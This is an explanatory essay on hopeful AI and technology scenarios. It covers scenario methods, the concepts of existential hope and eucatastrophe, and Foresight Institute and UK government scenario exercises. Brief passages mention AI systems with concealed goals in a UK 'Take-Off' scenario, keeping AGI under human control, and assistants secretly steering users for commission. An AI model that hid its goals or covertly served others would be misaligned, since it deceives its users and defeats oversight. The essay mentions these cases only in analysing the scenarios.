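# Hopeful long-run scenarios for AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology: what they say, how they are built, and whether they get enough attention

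## What is a hopeful scenario, and what is "existential hope"?

A hopeful scenario is a detailed account of a future in which powerful technology turns out well. Scenarios about artificial intelligence, biotechnology and nanotechnology take the form of essays, short stories and dated timelines, and cover anything from the next ten years to the whole remaining human future. Non-profits that promote them include the Foresight Institute, which has followed emerging technologies for about forty years, and the Future of Life Institute, which is better known for its warnings about AI. Supporters say that public discussion dwells on catastrophe and gives people little idea of what to aim for. Sceptics doubt that anyone can describe a distant good future credibly, or that describing it helps to bring it about.

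Four terms recur in this writing. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at almost every intellectual task. Biotechnology uses and alters living things, including their cells and genes, to make medicines, crops and materials. Nanotechnology is engineering at the scale of billionths of a metre, and its most ambitious form would build products by controlling where individual atoms bond.

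### Forecasts, scenarios and plans

Suppose that four people write about AI tutors in schools.

One of them forecasts that in 2035, six in ten of the world's secondary-school pupils will use an AI tutor every week. Somebody can check this in 2035 by counting the pupils.

Another author writes an exploratory scenario, which starts from today's schools and asks what could happen. Tutoring software becomes very cheap. Rich districts use it to free teachers for small classes, while poor districts use it to replace teachers. By 2035 exam results have risen everywhere, but the gap between rich and poor districts has doubled. The same author may write a companion piece in which one early decision about public purchasing goes differently and the gap closes. Neither story is a prediction, so failing to come true doesn't count against it. The stories should be judged by whether each step could follow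 from the one before, and whether reading both helps an education minister make better decisions.

A normative scenario starts with a desired future and works backwards to the steps that would lead to it, a method called backcasting. For example, a scenario might describe a 2045 in which every child has patient individual teaching in their own language, along with adults who have time for them. That would probably require tutors that are safe for young children and a different kind of teaching job by 2040. The next step is to work out what would have to come before those. A scenario of this kind can fail because no route leads to the chosen future, or because readers do not want that future.

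The last author works at the ministry and writes a plan, the only one of these texts that commits anyone to action. Under the plan, the ministry will pay for trials in 200 schools from September 2027, a named official will run them, and they will stop if reading scores fall.

Researchers who study the future make similar distinctions. *Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006) sorts scenarios by whether the user wants to know what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a given target. It counts some forecasts as scenarios because many practitioners do, though it acknowledges that early scenario writers would not have. The stricter usage, which excludes forecasts, suits hopeful writing better because readers can easily mistake a scenario with dates for a prediction. *The Methodological Basis for Low Carbon Scenarios* (Hughes, 2011), which reviews earlier classifications,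 reports that some separate a "chain", which tells a succession of events, from a "snapshot", which shows only the end state. A portrait of a happy school in 2045 with no account of how it came about is a snapshot. It may show readers what the author values, but it gives them no causal story to check.

Futures researchers also classify the futures themselves, often with a diagram known as the futures cone. Its history, as Voros (2017), in *The Futures Cone, use and history*, traces it, runs from a list of four classes that Norman Henchey drew up in 1978 through cone drawings of 1990 and 1994. Voros separates the classes by their verbs:

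- A *possible* future might happen, given knowledge that nobody has yet. Voros's example is warp drive.
- A *plausible* future could happen on the present understanding of physics and society.
- A *probable* future is likely to happen, usually because current trends point to it.
- A *preferable* future ought to happen, in the judgement of whoever is speaking.

The forecast about tutors belongs among the probable futures. The exploratory scenario covers a wider range, including plausible futures and sometimes merely possible ones. A sensible plan aims for a future that is both preferable and plausible. The normative scenario is harder to place because "preferable" is a value judgement, while "probable", "plausible" and "possible" are judgements about what could happen or is likely to. Voros points out that a preferred future can lie anywhere in the cone, from a continuation of present trends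 to what most people would call preposterous. An author who has shown that a future would be wonderful therefore still has to argue that it is plausible.

All these labels are opinions held at a particular time. Voros's standard example is the first Moon landing, which started as "preposterous" and moved through most of the categories before it happened. Many hopeful scenarios about AI depend on superintelligence or on machines that build with atoms, and much of the argument over these scenarios is about which category those technologies belong in.

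### Where scenario work came from

The scenario method began as a way of thinking about catastrophe. According to strategy+business, Herman Kahn started telling brief stories in the late 1940s about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. He was then a young analyst at RAND, a research organisation set up in 1946 to work for the US Air Force. Hughes reports that Kahn is credited with borrowing the word "scenario" from the film industry. Kahn argued that people had to think a nuclear war through to learn which civil preparations would save lives and which diplomatic moves would calm a crisis or inflame it.

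French planners were meanwhile doing something closer to today's hopeful scenarios. Gaston Berger founded a centre for the study of the future in 1957, and the movement that grew from it, *La Prospective*, soon shaped the national plan for the early 1960s. While RAND's analysts studied how the United States should react to events outside its control, the French planners studied which parts of their country's future the government could influence. Because the government could not do this alone, they wrote what they called "scientific utopias" to win other groups over to a shared goal. Hughes quotes the planner Pierre Massé, who saw the task less as predicting a probable future than as "preparing one that is hoped for".

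Other companies took up scenarios after the oil firm Shell did. Wack (1985), who ran the department responsible, describes Shell's experience in *Scenarios*. Shell's planning system looked six years ahead and assumed that past trends would continue. Longer-range studies suggested that the oil market would shift in favour of sellers, which extending past trends would not show, and in 1971 the company began to experiment with scenarios. The first attempts failed. In France, Wack's team combined two uncertainties, how much natural gas there would be and whether the government would open up the oil market, to produce four tidy scenarios, but these didn't help anyone make decisions. A later set for Shell's top management covered a wide range of futures and was internally consistent, but it didn't help them make decisions either.

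Wack says the work became useful when the planners stopped combining unknowns and studied what was already settled. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, for example, a flood will reach the cities downstream within days. Similarly, Iran's oil reserves shrank quickly relative to its output in all four scenarios, so Iran would sooner or later want higher prices more than higher production. The *Harvard Business Review*, which published the article, credits the scenarios with preparing Shell's managers for the 1973 oil crisis, though not for its timing. Wack is not a neutral source on that success, but his account of the failures is persuasive. It also applies to hopeful writing, because a set of attractive futures can be varied and consistent without giving readers anything to act on.

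Backcasting developed in energy research. An analyst who wants a country to run on little oil or carbon in fifty years learns little from current trends, because they lead to a different outcome. John Robinson set out the method for energy policy in 1982, and Hughes found that later low-carbon studies drew their approach from Robinson's papers.

### Three definitions of catastrophe

Unlike these planners, philosophers who study human extinction needed to say how good or bad a future was on a scale that covers all of history. "Existential hope", in the sense that concerns writers on AI, comes from *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015), a four-page report by two of these philosophers, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They were trying to fix the definition of an existential *risk*, which is the chance of an existential catastrophe, and arrived at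 the hopeful concept as a result.

They begin with the simplest definition, that an existential catastrophe is an event that causes "the end of existence of our descendants", meaning extinction. They then give a counterexample, Example A, in which a totalitarian regime takes over the Earth and watches everyone so closely that rebellion is impossible. The regime lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano fills the sky with ash, farming stops for decades and the last humans die. By the simple definition, the catastrophe is the eruption. Yet nearly everything worth having was lost when the regime took hold, and after that some disaster was bound to cause extinction eventually.

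The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already offered a wider definition, under which an existential catastrophe is either the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential for desirable development. This definition correctly places the catastrophe in Example A at the takeover. Example B is the same, except that humanity has a slight chance of one day escaping the regime. If the takeover in Example B isn't an existential catastrophe, the term leaves out the sort of event that people who worry about existential risk want to prevent. If it is one and humanity later escapes, the definition's requirement of permanence wasn't met.

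Cotton-Barratt and Ord say the problem is that humanity's potential comes in degrees. The philosopher Hilary Greaves later made the same point in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), using the example of a global dictatorship that has about a 1% chance of being overthrown. If "potential" means the best future still open to humanity, the dictatorship has destroyed none of it, because that future is still possible, though very unlikely. A usable definition therefore has to take account of how likely the good futures are.

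The third definition therefore counts as an existential catastrophe anything that wipes out "a large fraction of expected value". Expected value is the average value of all the ways the future could go, weighted by how likely each one is. "Value" means whatever we care about, which the report leaves open. The probabilities are meant to be objective, so widespread pessimism about the future does not itself count as a catastrophe.

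### The parallel definition, with numbers

Cotton-Barratt and Ord define an existential eucatastrophe as an event that leaves "much more expected value after the event than before". They took the word "eucatastrophe" from J. R. R. Tolkien, who added the Greek prefix for "good" to "catastrophe" to name the sudden happy turn near the end of a fairy tale. Existential hope is the chance of such an event, just as existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe, which would destroy most of the expected value of the future.

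Adding numbers to Example B shows how both definitions apply. Suppose the future is worth 100 if humanity is free and 0 if the regime lasts permanently, ignoring any value in life under the regime. At the takeover, humanity has a 10% chance of eventual escape, so the expected value of the future is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 0 = 10. Later, it is settled whether humanity will escape.

| Event | Expected value before | Expected value after | Change | Verdict |
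|---|---|---|---|---|
| The regime takes over | 100 | 10 | loses 90% | catastrophe |
| Humanity escapes | 10 | 100 | grows tenfold | eucatastrophe |
| Escape becomes impossible | 10 | 0 | loses all that was left | catastrophe |

A history that ends in escape therefore contains one catastrophe and one eucatastrophe, while a history in which escape becomes impossible contains two catastrophes. The takeover counts as a catastrophe in both cases, which avoids the difficulty with Bostrom's wording, where later events could change that judgement.

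Permanently losing the chance of escape removes only 10 units, a ninth of what the takeover removed. It still counts, because the definition measures a loss against what remained just before it. From inside the regime, a 10% chance of gaining 90 and a 90% chance of losing 10 cancel exactly, because the expected value of 10 already takes both outcomes into account. Better odds of escape would raise that expected value. A resistance movement that increased the chance of escape from 10% to 20% would double it, from 10 to 20, before anyone was free. The concept might therefore matter for action, because people can make a good event more likely without being able to guarantee it.

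One real example in the report is the origin of life, which was probably an existential eucatastrophe because the planet's prospects may have become far better once it had life. Multicellular life and intelligence may also qualify, to the extent that they were not inevitable. More generally, passing any "great filter", the economist Robin Hanson's term for an improbable step on the way from dead matter to a lasting civilisation, qualifies. Greaves adds the industrial revolution as a plausible past case, and lists space settlement, human enhancement and advanced AI that is friendly to people as future candidates.

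### Does the mirror image add anything?

Cotton-Barratt and Ord themselves raise the possible objection that missing a eucatastrophe is already a catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, which compares the actual future with the best that humanity could have reached. If people could have built a civilisation worth 1,000 but remain for ever at 100, they have lost most of their potential, even though no disaster struck. Someone who uses the definition strictly therefore doesn't need a separate word for hope.

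Their answer is that people find it easier to think about events than about non-events. If life could have arisen on a planet but never did, one can describe the planet's history as an existential catastrophe stretched over billions of years in which nothing happened, but it is much clearer to say that a eucatastrophe failed to occur. This is a fair defence of the word on grounds of convenience, but in making it they concede that part of the difference between reducing risk and increasing hope lies in the choice of baseline.

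Greaves takes that thought further by asking when working for a eucatastrophe differs from working against a catastrophe. She defines a eucatastrophe a little more tightly, as an event that increases the expected value of the future by an amount comparable to or greater than its existing level. Her argument uses an abstract proposition S, but an AI example with invented numbers is easier to follow. Suppose that the arrival of superintelligence either goes well, leaving a future worth 100, or goes badly, leaving one worth 10, and that extinction is worth 0.

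If the good and bad outcomes are equally likely, the future's expected value is now 55. The good outcome would raise it by 45 and the bad one would lower it by 45, about four fifths of the present value in each case. The good outcome is then roughly a eucatastrophe and the bad one roughly a catastrophe. Anything that makes the good outcome more likely therefore both reduces existential risk and increases existential hope, so the same work could go by either name.

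The equivalence fails when one outcome is nearly certain. With a 95% chance of success, the future is worth 95.5. Success would add only 4.5, too little to count as a eucatastrophe, while failure would remove about 90% of the value. With a 5% chance of success, the future is worth 14.5. Success would multiply that almost sevenfold, while failure would remove less than a third of it. An optimist about AI should therefore see mainly catastrophes to avoid and a pessimist mainly a eucatastrophe to hope for, which is nearly the reverse of how optimists and pessimists usually talk.

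Greaves allows one other exception, which depends on what counts as an event. One might reasonably call the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet a eucatastrophe without calling its absence a catastrophe, because founding the settlement is plainly an event, while never settling any planet does not happen on a particular day.

Greaves is also unconvinced by the report's account of who is already seeking existential hope. Cotton-Barratt and Ord distinguish people who try to avert specific threats from people who try to make the world robustly prepared for whatever comes, and they say only the second group seeks existential hope. Greaves finds the connection between preparation and existential hope unclear, because if what comes is more danger, preparing for it is an indirect way to reduce risk. Her objection seems right. Good early-warning systems and steady institutions make a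 world better placed to survive, but they don't imply a sudden gain in value.

Greaves does not dismiss the concept. It naturally describes the dictatorship with the narrow way out, because one can say both that the takeover was worth almost any effort to prevent and that things later turned out far better than anyone had reason to expect. She leaves open whether there are plausible future eucatastrophes that people can make more likely, and at what cost. The 2015 report does not estimate this either. The definitions also do not settle how to weigh flourishing against survival.

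### How the term widened

The name was a problem from the start. In the discussion under *Increasing existential hope as an effective cause*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant explained that early drafts of the report used only "existential eucatastrophe", but someone pointed out that most readers would see "catastrophe" in it and assume something bad. English has no ordinary word for the chance of a good thing, so the report used "hope". Another participant complained that "existential" sounds like existentialism and preferred "astronomical benefits". That worry was reasonable, because Existentialhope.com, a website that Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute had started by 2018, included a page of key texts from the history of existentialism, as Moore (2018) noted in recommending the site. Some philosophers also use "existential hope" for an older idea, found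 in Gabriel Marcel and Josef Pieper, of a hope that lets a person find meaning in life.

On Duettmann's website, "existential hope" meant something looser than a probability. In Quartz's *"Existential Hope" is the website the world needs*, Duettmann contrasts it with "existential angst" and argues that optimistic visions move people to act more than dystopian ones do. She suggests that the way to a good long-term future may be to concentrate more on the possibilities that make it worth reaching and less on the risks that stand in the way. The 2015 report does not depend on this claim about human motivation. The Foresight Institute has since given the name to a programme with a podcast and fellowships, and its *Existential Hope* page describes the aim as coordination "towards flourishing futures". A notice for *Existential Hope Day*, an event at which Ord was to speak, focuses on how to reach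 a really good outcome "rather than just survival".

A newsletter from the Foresight Institute still quotes the older definition, glosses "eucatastrophe" as "good surprise" and offers a small cryptocurrency prize for a better word. It also shows how far usage had moved. Christine Peterson, a co-founder of the institute, had suggested that one event to inspire existential hope would be the return of a dog to active life after cryopreservation (storage at very low temperature). The newsletter invites readers to describe a day in the life of a world where this has happened.

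Reviving the dog would count as a eucatastrophe under the 2015 definition only if it greatly raised the expected value of the whole future. More likely, it would be good news about what medicine could later do. Greaves illustrates the difference between an event and news of it with a case in which a dictatorship has used AI to make itself permanent, and only its inner circle knows. When the public finds out, people's expectations collapse, but Greaves would rather say that the catastrophe happened at the takeover and that the discovery is merely evidence of it. She therefore considers what an event would bring about, not what it would reveal. By the same reasoning, a revived dog could give people excellent grounds for hope without being a eucatastrophe.

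SJ Beard, a philosopher at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, uses the phrase in yet another way. In a talk announced by CSER, Beard takes existential hope to be the possibility that humanity is the first species on Earth able both to contemplate its own annihilation and to shape its future so as to avoid it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had called avoiding annihilation reducing existential risk. Beard describes this as looking at the same problems from another side, meant to draw attention to what needs to change and how ordinary people can take part.

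The fullest statement of existential hope is Beard's (2025) book *Existential Hope*, which argues that the future depends on people overcoming a sense of individual powerlessness and finding shared hopes and collective wisdom. Cherry's (2025) *Book review* in the *Church Times* describes this hope as the fruit of other virtues: the courage to face problems, the curiosity to understand them and the compassion to work on them with others. Hope in this sense is different from a cheerful temperament. It also can't be expressed as a percentage, unlike the chance of escaping Example B's regime.

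Beard also distrusts utopias, which many hopeful scenarios set out to describe. One chapter is titled "Utopia is a Dangerous Place", and Cherry notes that the book is critical of striving for utopia throughout. Beard gave a similar warning in *Can You Build a Great Future by Just Being a Good Person?*, an interview on the Foresight Institute's podcast, whose stated purpose includes mapping "the futures worth aiming for". There, Beard warns against aiming for a "happy ever after" and argues that improving things one generation at a time is less likely to backfire. If Beard is right, there is reason to be wary of backcasting from a finished society in 2100, however attractive, and to prefer scenarios that end much sooner.

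## How do institutes build hopeful scenarios?

Organisations that build hopeful scenarios usually set them well before 2100. The Foresight Institute's course is about 2035. The Future of Life Institute set its contest in 2045, partly because most people now alive could expect to see that year. The British government's scenarios for AI describe 2030, each with a short outlook to 2040.

The methods differ most in when the author decides that the future is good. In worldbuilding and backcasting, the author decides this first, whereas exploratory work may or may not lead to a future anyone would want.

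### The Foresight Institute and its Existential Hope programme

Christine Peterson and Eric Drexler, one of the originators of nanotechnology, founded the Foresight Institute in 1986. The institute began with nanotechnology and now also covers secure AI, neurotechnology, the biology of ageing and space. Its *About* page lists grants, events, prizes and fellowships as its tools, and Peterson as interim president. In *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, a call for proposals that closed in October 2026, the institute offered researchers funding, office space and computing power at hubs in San Francisco and Berlin.

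The Foresight Institute's Existential Hope programme, which Beatrice Erkers directs, works on scenarios. On its podcast, guests such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell describe the future they hope for and how their work contributes to it. The institute also supports seven early-career scientists and entrepreneurs a year as Existential Hope fellows. The programme includes a free worldbuilding course and several prizes. In 2026 it offered $10,000 for the best meme, short video or other brief piece about a realistic, hopeful future. Staff choose the finalists and the institute's community votes on the winner. The criteria include accuracy and the likelihood that people will share the piece widely. These two criteria are hard to satisfy together, because people probably won't widely share a meme that also explains the obstacles to the future it describes.

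Some of the money comes from the Future of Life Institute, whose *Foresight Institute* (2026) lists a recommended grant of $485,000 to expand the Existential Hope programme. The two organisations have also run a joint event, and Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, lectures in the Foresight Institute's course. So when one of them praises hopeful scenarios, the other's agreement is not independent evidence.

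The programme's most unusual product is a catalogue of "hyper-entities". *Hyper-Entities*, by Petrini and Erkers, defines these as systems that do not exist yet but around which people already organise, invest and tell stories. A commercial fusion power station would be a reasonable example, since investors have put large sums into companies that hope to build one. Petrini and Erkers collected more than 300 candidates from podcast transcripts, research essays and worlds submitted by the public, and kept 39.

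To qualify, a candidate needs at least 18 of 27 points, with up to three points on each of nine scales. Five scales rate the candidate itself, including how plausible it is and how detailed its design is. The other four measure how much money, coordination, discussion and institutional change it already attracts. An excellent idea that nobody has noticed would fail, because it could score at most 15. The catalogue is therefore useful as a record of what people already expect, but not for finding neglected possibilities.

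### Worldbuilding

Worldbuilding comes from fiction, where novelists and film studios work out the history, politics and technology of an invented world so that every story set there is consistent. The Future of Life Institute borrowed the technique in 2022 for a contest about the real world. The institute's *Worldbuilding competition* page reports that 352 people in 144 teams from 44 countries took part, and that 20 worlds reached the final.

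The organisers fixed the starting conditions. The year is 2045, and AGI has existed for at least five years. The United States, the European Union and China maintain an uneasy balance of power, while India, Africa and South America are rising quickly. There has been no major war or other global catastrophe, and the world is not a dystopia.

Entrants had to submit four things, and each made it harder to be vague about something.

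The timeline needed two events and one statistic for every year from 2022 to 2045, about seventy entries in all, so teams had to choose dates for changes that an essay could place vaguely "by mid-century". Suppose that a team wants world life expectancy to reach 95 by 2045. It was about 73 in 2022, so it has to rise by 22 years in 23 years. If the gain depends on medicines that AGI invents, and AGI arrives in 2040, the latest date that the rules allow, most of the rise must come in the final five years. The team then has to explain how new treatments got through trials and reached billions of people in that time. If AGI arrives in 2030 instead, there is more time to develop and distribute the treatments, but the politics become harder because governments have less time to prepare.

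Each team also wrote two stories of 750 to 1,000 words, each about a day in one person's life in 2045. In the Future of Life Institute's *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI's Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), a podcast interview with two of the organisers, Aguirre gives the example of a character who gets into a self-driving car, so the writer has to decide who owns the car, what happens if the passenger has been drinking, and whether the car spies on its passengers. Writing about two people also let a team show how evenly the benefits had spread, though the rules allowed it to choose two comfortable people.

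The teams then answered a set of questions, with fewer than 250 words for each answer. Many of the questions were about how the world had overcome particular problems. Yelizarova mentions keeping AI safe and preventing another pandemic. Because every team had the same questions, even a team mainly interested in medicine or cities had to address the control of AGI. But 250 words is very little for a problem that researchers have not solved.

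The fourth item was an original non-text work, such as a picture, video or piece of music. To make it, a team had to decide what its world looked or sounded like, but this does little to show that the world could come about. The work also served the organisers' aim, as they hoped to pass the worlds on to storytellers.

The first prize was $20,000, or double that for a team of five, because the organisers wanted people to collaborate. The average team had only about 2.4 members. The schedule gave the public a month to vote and comment on the finalists before the judges ranked them.

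Aguirre acknowledges a tension in the ground rules. Machines in this 2045 can do most jobs, including intellectual ones, yet the great powers are the same as today and the world is not radically different. Entrants must explain how people kept control of AGI and which institutions they needed to do it. This requirement is the best feature of the contest, but it is also where assuming a good outcome is the biggest drawback, because entrants know in advance that whatever they describe has worked. A team might credit an international inspection agency with keeping the peace. It never has to ask how the agency would cope if one of the great powers cheated and the others found out too late, because a world in which that led to war would break the rules. Judges can catch contradictions within a world, but they can't learn how often such agencies fail from 144 worlds that were all required to be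 peaceful.

Worldbuilding has a better record as a way to find ideas. In 2019 the Future of Life Institute held the Augmented Intelligence Summit, a meeting of about 40 or 50 people with similar ground rules. Participants imagined AI assistants with a fiduciary duty, the legal duty of a lawyer or financial adviser to act in a client's interest. Such an assistant could not secretly work for another company. Aguirre reports that the idea led to two published papers and doubts that the group would have thought of it otherwise. Aguirre is not a neutral judge of the institute's own meeting, but the claim is modest. The idea can also be judged on its own merits, however unlikely the imagined world was.

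### The Foresight Institute's course and challenge

The Foresight Institute offers a smaller, more accessible version, a free online course that takes about an hour and a half. Beatrice Erkers announced it in *We made a course about AI, the future & hope*. The guest lecturers include Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, and Ada Palmer, a historian and science fiction author. On LessWrong, a forum where many members worry about AI, the institute wrote that the course was probably "not breaking new conceptual ground" for people who already know the risks, and recommended it for teaching and outreach.

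Participants fill in Existential Hope's *Worldbuilding Course Worksheet* during the course. They choose a hope, a technology that serves it, a few values and a way of governing that upholds at least two of those values. They finish with a summary that includes one major crisis and how people overcame it.

The worksheet's 2035 is in some ways harsher than the contest's 2045. Automation has badly disrupted office work, public support has not kept pace, and access to the benefits of AI is unjust. But the course is much more lenient about control. Its premise is that AI is still a tool under human direction, so participants don't have to explain how people kept control. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of scenarios for British policymakers, describes AI systems as already highly autonomous and forecasts more autonomy by 2030. A participant who accepts that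 account might reasonably want to spend the whole course on how AI could remain under human direction.

In May 2026 Existential Hope opened a $10,000 AI Futures Challenge to people who had taken the course. It offered $5,000 for the best overall world and $1,000 each for the best visuals, technology, institution and transformed sector, and for the most inspiring vision. Entries closed on 30 June, and the winners were due in mid-July. Existential Hope reported on its podcast that a world built around prediction markets won an earlier challenge, which was set in 2045.

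The institute's page on the *AI Futures Worldbuilding Course* lists four judging criteria:

- *Imagination*: whether the world shows the judges something new.
- *Ambition grounded in reality*: whether someone could trace a path to it from today.
- *Coherence*: whether technology, society, daily life and conflict fit together.
- *Hopefulness*: whether the future is worth building towards without seeming naive.

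An entrant can fail the second and third criteria. But entrants get no credit for discovering that an attractive future can't be reached, which would be one of the more valuable things they could find out. The worksheet partly makes up for this by requiring participants to say which part of their plan might be too idealistic and how they could make it more realistic.

### Backcasting and technology maps

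The course includes a short backcasting exercise. Participants describe success in 2035, write down what happened in 2033 and 2030 to make it possible, and name one action somebody could take today. In an invented example, the goal is that in 2035 half the adults in one country use a fiduciary assistant, an AI with a legal duty to act in their interest.

- **2035:** People trust the duty because companies that break it pay for doing so. Somebody must therefore have enforced it already.
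- **2033:** A customer has won a case against a company whose assistant recommended a worse mortgage because the lender paid commission. The court needed evidence that the commission had changed the advice, which one customer could not have collected alone.
- **2030:** Parliament has passed a law that defines the duty and lets independent laboratories test assistants for hidden bias. Members voted for it after seeing that such tests work.
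- **Today:** A consumer agency has to decide whether to pay for a trial. Its testers would give ten assistants the same 500 shopping tasks twice, once with a commission on offer and once without, and count how often the recommendation changed.

The first step turns out to be a fairly cheap experiment, even though the goal sounded like a job for lawyers. Backcasting is good at finding unexpected first steps like this, but it does much less to show that the later steps will follow. Parliament could ignore a successful trial. There are also other routes to the goal. For example, insurers might achieve much of the same result without a new law by refusing to cover any assistant that takes commissions. The exercise also doesn't compare the trial with other uses of the agency's money.

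Dated steps at least let people notice when a step has been missed. If a law due by 2030 hasn't passed, the 2035 goal needs a new route. When the Foresight Institute published AI Pathways, its pair of scenarios for 2035, it worked with the forecasting site Metaculus to publish questions about key milestones, as its *Two new AI futures mapped out* explains. Outsiders could then estimate how likely each milestone was, which someone writing a backcast has little reason to ask.

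A technology map, or "tech tree", shows which developments depend on others, whereas a backcast shows dates. Its author starts with a capability, lists everything that has to exist first, and does the same for each item on that list. The Foresight Institute released one for secure AI in June 2025. In the assistants example, both the laboratories and the courts would need reliable records of what an assistant knew and what it recommended. A map would show record-keeping as a single box with lines to the laboratories and the courts. Agreeing on a format for those records might therefore be a better first step than the trial, which the dated list above doesn't show. Maps work best where engineers already know roughly what the parts are. They are weak at identifying steps that nobody has thought of yet and at showing whether customers or voters want the final capability.

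### Workshops

Some of this work happens in workshops that last a day or two. *Existential Hope Day 2023* (Duettmann and Erkers, 2023) describes a gathering in San Francisco where people from several fields discussed subjects ranging from AI in conflict resolution to human settlements beyond Earth. Covering such a wide range helps people meet, but it makes it hard for them to finish anything.

A year later, on 5 and 6 February 2024, the Foresight Institute and the Future of Life Institute held a hackathon in the same city, with a narrower task. At a hackathon, a short event, teams race to produce a first version of something. These teams worked on institutions that could steer transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as deeply as the industrial revolution did, towards a flourishing future.

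Institutions suit such an event because a team that proposes one has to say who would belong to it, what powers it would have and who would fund it, and critics can assess those details more easily than a general vision. Two days is long enough to outline an institution, but far too short to find out whether any government would join. People who attend an event called Existential Hope are also likely to agree on a lot already, so a proposal may not meet serious opposition until it reaches an official whose budget it would take. One remedy is red-teaming, in which a second group looks for ways the first group's plan could fail. Gary Ackerman teaches it in a guest lecture on the institute's course.

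### Exploring combinations of uncertainties

In July 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published five exploratory scenarios for advanced AI, mainly for policymakers. It used morphological analysis, in which the analyst lists the main uncertainties, gives each a few possible outcomes, writes out every combination and strikes out those that make no sense.

The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors that could alter major decisions about AI. It removed factors that mostly act through others, such as a public backlash, and factors that mostly result from others, such as job losses. It turned the remaining nine into yes-or-no questions with exact definitions. One question is whether a multilateral safety agreement exists, which requires at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, to adopt a binding framework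 that restricts AI development above some threshold. Another is whether AI agents can make the whole process of AI research at least three times faster.

Nine yes-or-no questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of answers. To reduce the number, the authors looked for pairs and trios of answers that do not fit together. For example, they judged that the United States and China would not enter an all-out AI race unless AI could automate AI research, since governments would otherwise not see it as urgent enough. Because the other seven answers can vary, ruling out this pair removes 2⁷ = 128 sets, a quarter of the total.

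The authors sorted what was left into about ten types of future and drafted them year by year. Twenty experts from universities, civil society and government commented on the drafts. The centre deliberately excluded people who worked for AI companies. In the first draft the arms race led to acute conflict, but some reviewers thought a long stand-off was also plausible, so the final version has both endings. The five scenarios are The Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. The centre considered giving each a probability but decided not to.

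The procedure's great merit is that it produces futures nobody would have thought to write down. It can also seem more rigorous than it is, because people decide which combinations to remove. For example, one rule excludes any future in which there is no safety agreement, one developer is at least a year ahead of all its competitors, and the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. Those conditions contradict each other if the developer in front is American, but they can all hold if it is Chinese, so the rule removes a possible future that European policymakers might well want to consider.

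Another deletion matters more for hopeful scenarios. The authors left out worlds with powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but without large-scale misuse. They did so because they thought misuse was more relevant to policy and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable, not because they considered such worlds unlikely. The choice is defensible for readers whose job is to prepare for trouble, but it means that an exploratory set can omit a good future for reasons unrelated to its plausibility. The centre also chose to say little about day-to-day disruption, so its readers learn far less about ordinary life than readers of the contest's short stories.

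The UK's Government Office for Science used a similar technique for its first set of AI scenarios in 2023, with contributions from more than 70 experts. The office started with five uncertainties, each with two extremes, which gave 32 combinations. It cut these combinations to 13 by testing every outcome against every other. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. For the June 2026 update, the office rewrote all the scenarios and added a sixth uncertainty by separating AI's effect on jobs from how widely people use AI.

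| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Little extra growth, limited job losses, most harms contained |
| Open Frontier | Better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Many competing developers, modest growth, widespread malicious use |
| Augmented Growth | As good as most people at most cognitive tasks | An economic boom, many new jobs, shared safety standards among allies |
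| Transformation Economy | As good as most people at most cognitive tasks | High productivity, widespread job losses, profits that mostly go abroad |
| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Rapid scientific progress, an arms race, AI systems with concealed goals |

Augmented Growth is the closest of the five to a hopeful scenario. It did not come from the original 32 combinations and the vote. The office added it to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities, and the set would have been gloomier without it.

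Exploratory scenarios allow comparisons that a single hopeful scenario can't. AI is about equally capable in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, but in the first, people stay involved in most tasks and many find new jobs, while in the second, companies push them out. A minister who reads both can see that better AI would not by itself produce the happier result, and can look for policies that affect which result occurs.

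The office deliberately leaves new British government action out of the scenarios, because departments use them to test what such action might achieve. A backcast, by contrast, is meant to set out the actions. The five scenarios are therefore not an estimate of how well things could go for Britain, and the office notes that better futures are possible with the right intervention. The scenarios also generally assume that more capable AI will lead to more use of AI, so none of them describes a society that has very powerful AI and chooses to use it sparingly. The office accepts that this could happen, and some readers might prefer it to all five.

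### Writing forward from the present

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) follows one path in great detail. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI and had written a similar, shorter scenario in 2021. The team wrote one period at a time, beginning with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and repeated the process. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out a crisis in the roles of those involved, and took comments from more than 100 people. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

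Writing a scenario in chronological order makes it hard to skip the awkward parts. If a company trains a huge model in one chapter, it must have built the data centres in an earlier one, and its rivals have to react in the next. *AI 2027* reports that being concrete made the team notice questions and connections they had missed. It aims for predictive accuracy, so other people can check its accuracy later, and it is closer to a forecast than to an exploratory scenario.

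The weakness of AI 2027 is that each period depends on the one before. The scenario claims to be well grounded only up to the end of 2026, after which AI that speeds up AI research makes the trends much harder to extend. It also follows only one of many possible routes. A note added in November 2025 clarifies that 2027 was the authors' single most likely year for AGI at the time of publication, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

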